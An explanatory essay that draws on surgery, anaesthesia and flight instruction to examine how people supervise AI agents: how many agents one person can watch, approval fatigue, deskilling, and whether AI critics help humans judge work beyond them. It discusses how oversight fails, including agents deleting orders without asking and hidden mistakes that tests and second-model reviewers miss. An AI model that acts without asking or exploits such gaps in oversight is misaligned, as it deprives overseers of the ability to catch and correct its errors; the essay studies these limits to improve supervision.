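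Surgeons sometimes supervise two operations at once. Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for older people, requires the attending surgeon to be present for the "critical or key portions" of both. For the rest, the attending must be immediately available or arrange for a colleague to be. Gallant and Langerman (2018), in *How Should Trainee Autonomy and Oversight Be Managed*, call this overlapping surgery. They consider it unacceptable for the critical portions to coincide, which they call concurrent surgery. The rule leaves surgeons to judge which portions are critical.

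Gallant and Langerman discuss an invented case in which an attending helps one resident while another, in the next room, deals with heavy bleeding alone. The patient later needs a second operation. Complications can happen without anyone making a mistake, and because the attending wasn't there, she can't tell whether the resident made one. So a supervisor who divides their attention may also lose the evidence they need to decide how much independence to give the resident next time.

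Operations that overlap with another by the same surgeon don't seem to be much more dangerous for most patients. In 66,430 operations at eight centres, 1.9% of patients died in hospital after overlapping surgery, compared with 1.6% after other surgery, a difference that could be due to chance. The overlapping operations took about half an hour longer. Among high-risk patients, 5.8% died after overlapping surgery and 4.7% after other surgery, a statistically significant difference, so a surgeon with two rooms should be especially reluctant to leave a high-risk patient.

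Anaesthesia has better figures on how many people one supervisor can manage. In American hospitals, one anaesthesiologist often supervises several nurse anaesthetists in different rooms. Patients need the anaesthesiologist most when they go to sleep, when they wake up, or when something goes wrong, such as a sustained drop in oxygen.

Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts*, used a year of records from 24 operating rooms in Philadelphia to calculate on how many days supervision would have lapsed, meaning that for at least five minutes more patients were at a critical stage than there were anaesthesiologists to attend to them. Lapses would have occurred on 35% of days with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three.

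Most of these lapses would have happened before eight in the morning, when nearly every room put its first patient to sleep at about the same time. If that period is left out, a ratio of one to three would have produced lapses on 14% of days. Hospitals can prevent some of the early lapses by staggering the first operations or bringing in extra anaesthesiologists early. The number of rooms one doctor can manage therefore depends partly on the timetable.

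In a published reply, Abouleish and Stead objected that an operation can wait until an anaesthesiologist is free, and that anaesthesiologists cover for one another. Epstein and Dexter had already allowed for the second point by assuming that any anaesthesiologist could go to any room. The first point is fair. Many of the lapses would have made a patient wait about 22 minutes on average while the doctor finished with someone else, though that is too long for a patient whose oxygen is falling.

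A much larger study examined what happened to patients. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), published in JAMA Surgery, covered 578,815 patients at 23 American hospitals. It compared the share who died within 30 days or had a major complication, after matching patients for recorded differences:

| Operations the anaesthesiologist was covering, on average | Patients who died or had a major complication |
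|---|---|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

If the heavier load caused the difference, covering three to four operations instead of one to two harmed about seven more patients in every 1,000. The added risk to each patient is small, but it would amount to many patients across a country. The researchers could not assign patients at random, and hospitals that stretch their anaesthesiologists may also be short of other staff, which could explain some of the difference. But hospitals may also give busy anaesthesiologists simpler cases in ways the records don't capture, which would hide some of the harm. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, acknowledges in University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that others need to replicate the result.

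The anaesthesiologists were also supervising people who knew their work. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* explains that the study included rooms run by nurse anaesthetists and rooms where residents had little involvement. At the time of Epstein and Dexter's study, accreditation rules allowed an anaesthesiologist to supervise at most two residents. If covering three or four operations is risky even with experienced staff, it would probably be riskier with learners.

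### One person and several agents

Suppose the shopkeeper now has several agents, working on the website, the stock list and customers' emails. Each needs attention for 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. The chance that at least two need it at any given moment rises faster than the number of agents:

| Agents | Chance that two or more need attention at once |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
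| 5 | 8% |
| 10 | 26% |

Ten agents would take up all of the shopkeeper's time on average, so questions would pile up. Even if the chance of a clash at any moment is only 1%, at least one is likely over a full day. This is why lapses in supervision are common in hospitals even when each anaesthesiologist covers only two rooms.

The harm from a clash depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If it has stopped to ask a question, it can usually wait, and the shop loses only time. If it is deleting the wrong orders without asking, it needs attention immediately, like the patient whose oxygen is falling. A person can run more agents if the agents reliably stop when they need help, or if other software stops them. The shopkeeper could also stagger their starts, so that five plans don't arrive for review in the same ten minutes.

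People also need time to pick up where they left off. If an agent works alone for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can in theory keep five agents going, with no time to spare. If the person needs another five minutes to remember what the agent was doing, each visit takes ten minutes and the maximum falls to three. Software that gives a short, accurate summary of what has changed since the last visit might therefore allow one person to supervise more agents than a faster model would.

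Running several agents can also create work that nobody finishes. Rogelberg quotes the software engineer Francesco Bonacci, who used the time AI gave him to think of new projects, then handed them to more agents. He ended up with a pile of half-finished work and wrote, "The more fragmented your attention, the less you actually ship." This is only one person's experience, but it illustrates a problem that anaesthesiologists don't have, because starting a new operation takes much more than a typed instruction.

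### Which remedies fit

Heikoop and colleagues list six ways to keep people engaged with an automated car, drawn from an earlier review. Designers can avoid, reduce or change the supervision, or train, support or inform the driver. Nobody had established which works best. For an AI agent, avoiding supervision is often the most promising approach, since a person doesn't need to watch work in a sandbox or approve a command that can easily be undone.

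If agents asked for approval less often, people should judge the remaining requests better, but probably not well enough. If an agent asks 60 times and the last request is dangerous, a person would have about a 5% chance of refusing it, on Anthropic's figures. Removing 50 of the harmless requests might raise that to 17%, which would still let five out of six dangerous commands through. The remaining requests must therefore also be easier to judge. For example, a request could state how many orders a command will delete. It would also make sense to have an automatic check block the plainly dangerous commands, and to save the person's attention for plans and for decisions that depend on what they want.

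Breaks are a suitable remedy for vigilance decrement and mental fatigue. Researchers at Berkeley who spent eight months studying a technology firm with 200 employees suggest working with AI in set blocks of the day and stepping back before a difficult decision. Rogelberg presents this as advice, so it needs testing. The agent also has to stop during a break. If it keeps making changes while the shopkeeper has lunch, nobody is supervising it. Hospitals can't pause a patient, and cover for breaks is expensive. Epstein and Dexter calculated how often staff shortages would occur with one anaesthesiologist per three rooms. Excluding the early morning, the share of days with a shortage rose from 14% to 62% when they counted the staff needed to cover breaks.

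A replacement supervisor is fresher but knows less about what has happened. A new driving instructor, for example, doesn't know that a learner brakes late when chatting. Rotating supervisors should therefore work best when each decision can be judged on its own, as when physicians review an AI system's prescriptions. It is less suitable for an agent halfway through a long project, because the new supervisor may have to read the whole record first or trust the agent's summary of it.

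Reducing burnout takes changes to working conditions that prompts and timers can't make. Rahman and colleagues recommend more flexible schedules, better pay and a proper career path for flight instructors. For office workers, the "brain fry" researchers recommend limiting how many agents one person runs at once. Employers may be encouraging the opposite. beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), which reproduces part of the article, describes firms that encourage employees to oversee complex teams of agents, in some cases by rewarding them for the amount of text their AI systems process. An employee whose bonus depends on that amount has little reason to stop at three agents, or to turn off one they can no longer follow.

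## When the one supervised is more skilled or faster

A driving instructor drives better than the learner, and most of what instructors do depends on that. AI agents increasingly do tasks better than the people who oversee them. If an agent is only faster, people can make its actions reversible or check them before they are carried out. A difference in skill is harder to deal with, because extra time doesn't help someone who can't tell whether the work is right.

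### The argument from skill

The argument that the comparison with instructors fails for capable AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A supervisor has to recognise mistakes in the work.
2. Only someone who is better at the task can reliably recognise them.
3. Capable AI agents are better at many tasks than the people who oversee them.
4. So people can't reliably supervise these agents as instructors supervise learners.

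Agents are better than people at many tasks. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites a test of doctoral-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65% and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for less than $3 each on average. But Chandra and colleagues find agents poor at choosing interesting problems, or at switching to a simpler one when the first proves too hard, though they base this on their own experience rather than measurements.

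Supervisors can also limit the harm from mistakes they don't recognise, for example by keeping the agent in a sandbox.

The argument's weakest premise is that only a better performer can recognise mistakes. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 and 97 do. The shopkeeper can't program, but can place a test order and see whether the website accepts it. The usual reply is therefore that supervisors need enough skill to judge the work and stop it, but don't need to outperform whoever is doing it. They may not even need to know how to fix a mistake. If the website still rejects orders from Ireland, the shopkeeper can tell the agent and let it try again.

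This reply works only for mistakes that show in the result. A test order won't reveal that the new code stores customers' addresses where anyone can read them. The shopkeeper would have to know that this can happen and where to look for it. A supervisor therefore needs more skill when mistakes are harder to see.

Airlines already have less experienced pilots check more experienced ones, since the co-pilot monitors the captain whenever the captain is flying. Becker and Ayton's *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment* analysed 841 accidents and serious incidents from 2000 to 2020 and found that significantly more happened when the captain was flying than when the co-pilot was. Captains may keep the hardest landings for themselves, which would explain some of this. But a review of 18 studies, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, attributes the effect of who flies to the pilots' workload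 and their relative expertise and status. A qualified co-pilot knows enough to judge a captain's landing, but is probably a weaker check than another captain would be.

### An instructor and an experienced captain

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 operated by the Korean airline Asiana hit a sea wall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) reports that the captain flying the plane had 9,684 hours of experience but only about 34 in the 777, which he was still learning to fly. The instructor beside him had 3,208 hours in the 777 and was on his first flight as an instructor.

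The radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was out of service, so the trainee had to judge the descent without it. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the aircraft was too high and the trainee chose an autopilot setting that he thought would bring it down faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because he had already entered a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed that this had put the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power automatically, into a mode in which it no longer controlled the speed.

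Albright reproduces long extracts from the investigators' report, which give the last 35 seconds in detail:

| Time before impact | Height | Airspeed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 500 feet | 137 knots | The speed was right, but the aircraft was descending too fast with its engines idling |
| 19 seconds | 219 feet | 122 knots | The lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was far too low |
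| 11 seconds | 124 feet | 114 knots | This was about the last moment at which the pilots could have climbed away |
| 7 seconds | 90 feet | 110 knots | The instructor said "speed" and pushed the engines to high power |
| 3 seconds | 39 feet | 103 knots | The aircraft reached its lowest speed, with the stall warning active |

At 500 feet, the airline's rules required a go-around, in which the pilots climb away and try again. The aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the right path. The instructor could see this on the instruments without being the better pilot. To that extent, the crash supports the reply that a supervisor only needs to be able to judge and stop. But according to industry figures in the report, pilots continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to a landing, so they have often ignored the rule without harm.

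The instructor later recalled seeing a speed of 120 knots at about 200 feet, roughly 18 seconds before impact. He then had about seven seconds to start a successful go-around, but he acted about four seconds too late. Before acting, he said "it's low", and the trainee apparently thought he meant height. The trainee raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further. A clearer remark might have helped, although taking the controls would have been safer.

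Both pilots believed that the autothrottle was controlling the speed. Several other Asiana instructors also misunderstood how it worked, and one learned only after the crash that it could stop protecting the aircraft from flying too slowly. An instructor who shares a learner's mistaken belief is unlikely to catch the resulting error, however many hours he has flown.

Investigators also found that each pilot had thought the other was responsible for starting the go-around, according to *Lasting Impact* (Rosenkrans, 2015). The trainee suggested that he had held back out of deference to the instructor, according to KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster. He also remembered thinking that he would fail the flight, and be embarrassed, if all the runway lights turned red. The residents who didn't call their attendings had a similar worry about the people who graded them.

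The instructor's long experience flying the 777 had not prepared him to supervise someone else flying it. During his instructor training, no more experienced instructor had watched him supervise a trainee on a passenger flight. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to have experienced instructors watch new ones until they were proficient. Fatigue and the complicated autothrottle also contributed to the crash, and a single crash can't show which factor mattered most. Still, this one shows that being more skilled than the learner is not enough to supervise safely, so a person who could still outperform an AI agent might also stop it too late.

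### Who gets good results from an agent

Programming sessions give some idea of how much a person needs to know to direct a capable agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, listed the important decisions and judged who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

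Claude also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. It considered how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating measured expertise in the user's task, which was not necessarily programming. An accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert if they know exactly which accounting rules a program must apply and notice when it mishandles an unusual case.

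A session counted as a "verified success" only if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and the transcript contained at least one solid piece of evidence, such as passing tests. A session "hit trouble" if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors or repeated attempts.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
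| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success, sessions that hit trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned, sessions that hit trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, as we would expect if people need enough knowledge to judge the work but not mastery. Being a programmer made less difference. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with 26% for people in other jobs. A shopkeeper who understands the shop's orders may therefore direct an agent fairly well without being able to write the code.

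A model that classifies transcripts can compare hundreds of thousands of sessions in the same way, which human readers couldn't do, and researchers can check some of its labels. Automatic records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or changing code. This supports the labels for type of work, but not the ratings of expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

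The ratings of expertise and success also come from the same transcript, so one may influence the other. A user may sound more or less knowledgeable depending on how well the agent is doing. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupational group, but this doesn't remove the problem.

Verified success also depends on how much evidence the user leaves behind. A novice may get code as good as an expert's but end the session without asking for the tests that would show it works. This could partly explain why experts reach verified success about twice as often as novices, while the gap in partial success is much smaller.

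The study's most serious limit as evidence about oversight is that transcripts don't show mistakes nobody noticed. If the new code leaks customers' addresses, but the tests pass and the shopkeeper says thank you, the session looks like a success. So although the study is good evidence that sessions go better when users show they know the subject, it is weak evidence that these users catch the agent's hidden mistakes.

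### When the checker is wrong

A driving instructor who disagrees with a beginner is usually right, but a person who disagrees with a capable agent may not be. When Chandra and colleagues first marked GPT-6 Astra's answers, several seemed wrong. After consulting the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and all but one of the agent's seemingly wrong answers turned out to be right.

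Similar errors affect older physics tests. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review apparent mistakes by AI models on six of these tests. On the three drawn from public sources, the physicists attributed four of the 152 cases they reviewed to the model and the other 148 to flawed questions, wrong reference answers or bad grading. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the reference solution gave the same quantity in a different form, √6P/18.

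These reviews concentrated on answers that graders had marked wrong. If an agent made the same mistake as the reference solution, graders would have marked its answer right and nobody would have had a reason to recheck it. The corrected scores may therefore be slightly too high.

Suppose an agent is right 98% of the time and its reviewer 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 answers, only the reviewer will be wrong about 98 times, and only the agent will be wrong about 18 times. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the agent 84% of the time. A reviewer who always overruled the agent would lower accuracy from 98% to 90%. But a reviewer who rechecked the answer after each disagreement would re-examine about 116 answers and might find 18 of the agent's 20 mistakes.

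The second look must also be better than the first. The physicists could do this because they understood the calculation well enough to recognise their own error once they had a reason to look for it. If the shopkeeper and the agent disagree about a tax rule, the shopkeeper may not know enough to do the same and may have to ask an accountant.

### Supervisors who fall out of practice

Even supervisors who can judge the work today may gradually lose that ability. The World Economic Forum's article argues that people keep the skills they need for oversight by doing the work, which the AI system now does for them. Supervisors get less practice as the system improves.

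The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors then used the software on some days but not others, and the study included only examinations done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

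The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though other differences between the two periods could still explain some of it. Three months is also a short time for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to the software's help and looked less carefully when it was off. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so it isn't clear that they missed more of the dangerous growths.

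*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a commentary, reports that in a Japanese study, by contrast, doctors kept getting better over three years at finding adenomas without the software. Whether supervisors lose skill may depend on how much they still work unaided, but two studies from different countries aren't enough to tell.

Aviation regulators assume that skill fades. American pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days to carry passengers. Flight instructors must requalify every two years, for example by having enough students pass their tests or by taking a refresher course. But taking a refresher course doesn't show that an instructor could still save a bad landing.

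Pilots also need practice flying by hand. Asiana encouraged its pilots to use automation as much as possible. The NTSB thought that with more such practice in the 777, the trainee would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. It recommended more manual flying in training and on normal flights.

The World Economic Forum's article recommends that office workers, too, practise regularly without AI. This makes sense if they may have to take over the work. If they only have to judge the agent's work, they might learn more from an hour of looking for planted mistakes than from an hour of doing by hand what the agent does better. A company could test this by assigning half its reviewers to each kind of practice and comparing how many mistakes the two groups find a few months later.

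People who are new to a field, by contrast, may never acquire the skill. Chandra and colleagues note that some of their 50 problems would until recently have been suitable first projects for young physicists. An agent can now solve them in an afternoon, so a supervisor has less reason to assign them except as practice. But without such projects, fewer physicists may learn enough to find an error in a reference solution.

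### Judging work with an AI's help

A supervisor who can't judge an agent's work alone might get help from another AI system. Colonoscopy gives some reason for optimism. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI detection software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. The software helped because doctors could recognise most growths once it had pointed them out.

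Such help can also draw attention to the wrong things. In the Japanese study, doctors working without the software found significantly more large adenomas, and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The commentary suggests that the software may distract doctors by marking many trivial growths. If so, an assistant that lists 40 small faults in an agent's code could make the reviewer more likely to miss a serious one.

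These doctors could do the task themselves, so the trials don't show whether AI can help people judge work that is beyond them. The evidence on that question from 2025 and 2026 is thin and mostly indirect. People judge a model's answers better when its wording reflects how confident it is, but this doesn't help with mistakes the model makes confidently. Anthropic's automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than human testers did. That is a reason to let the check decide, but it doesn't show that seeing the check's verdict would improve a person's judgement.

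A direct test would give people work they couldn't do themselves, with some mistakes planted in it. One group would review it alone, another would review it with an AI critic, and a third would accept whatever the critic said. If the second group did no better than the third, the people would be adding nothing to the critic's review.

The clearest success so far is in mathematics. Anthropic reports that Claude worked largely by itself for 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Claude wrote it in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. Someone who couldn't write or even follow the proof can still accept the result if they trust that the checking program works and that the statement in Lean correctly expresses the theorem. Experts can examine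 both without reading the whole proof.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. The shopkeeper could have a second model review the agent's code, but the two models may have the same blind spots, as the two pilots did about the autothrottle. Suppose 10% of the agent's changes contain a mistake and the second model catches 80% of mistakes. That leaves 2% of changes with an undetected mistake. But if half the mistakes are of a kind that both models overlook, and the second model catches 80% of the rest, 6% of changes still contain a mistake.

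The shopkeeper can rely less on trust by asking the second model for objections that are easy to confirm. If the objection is that a change will delete paid orders, the shopkeeper can look for those orders in a test copy of the shop. But if it is that the encryption is weak, the shopkeeper has to believe one model or the other. If the second model finds nothing wrong, the shopkeeper has nothing to check. Hiring a programmer for a day to examine a random sample of the changes would then be more informative than asking a third model, because the programmer is less likely to have the same blind spots.
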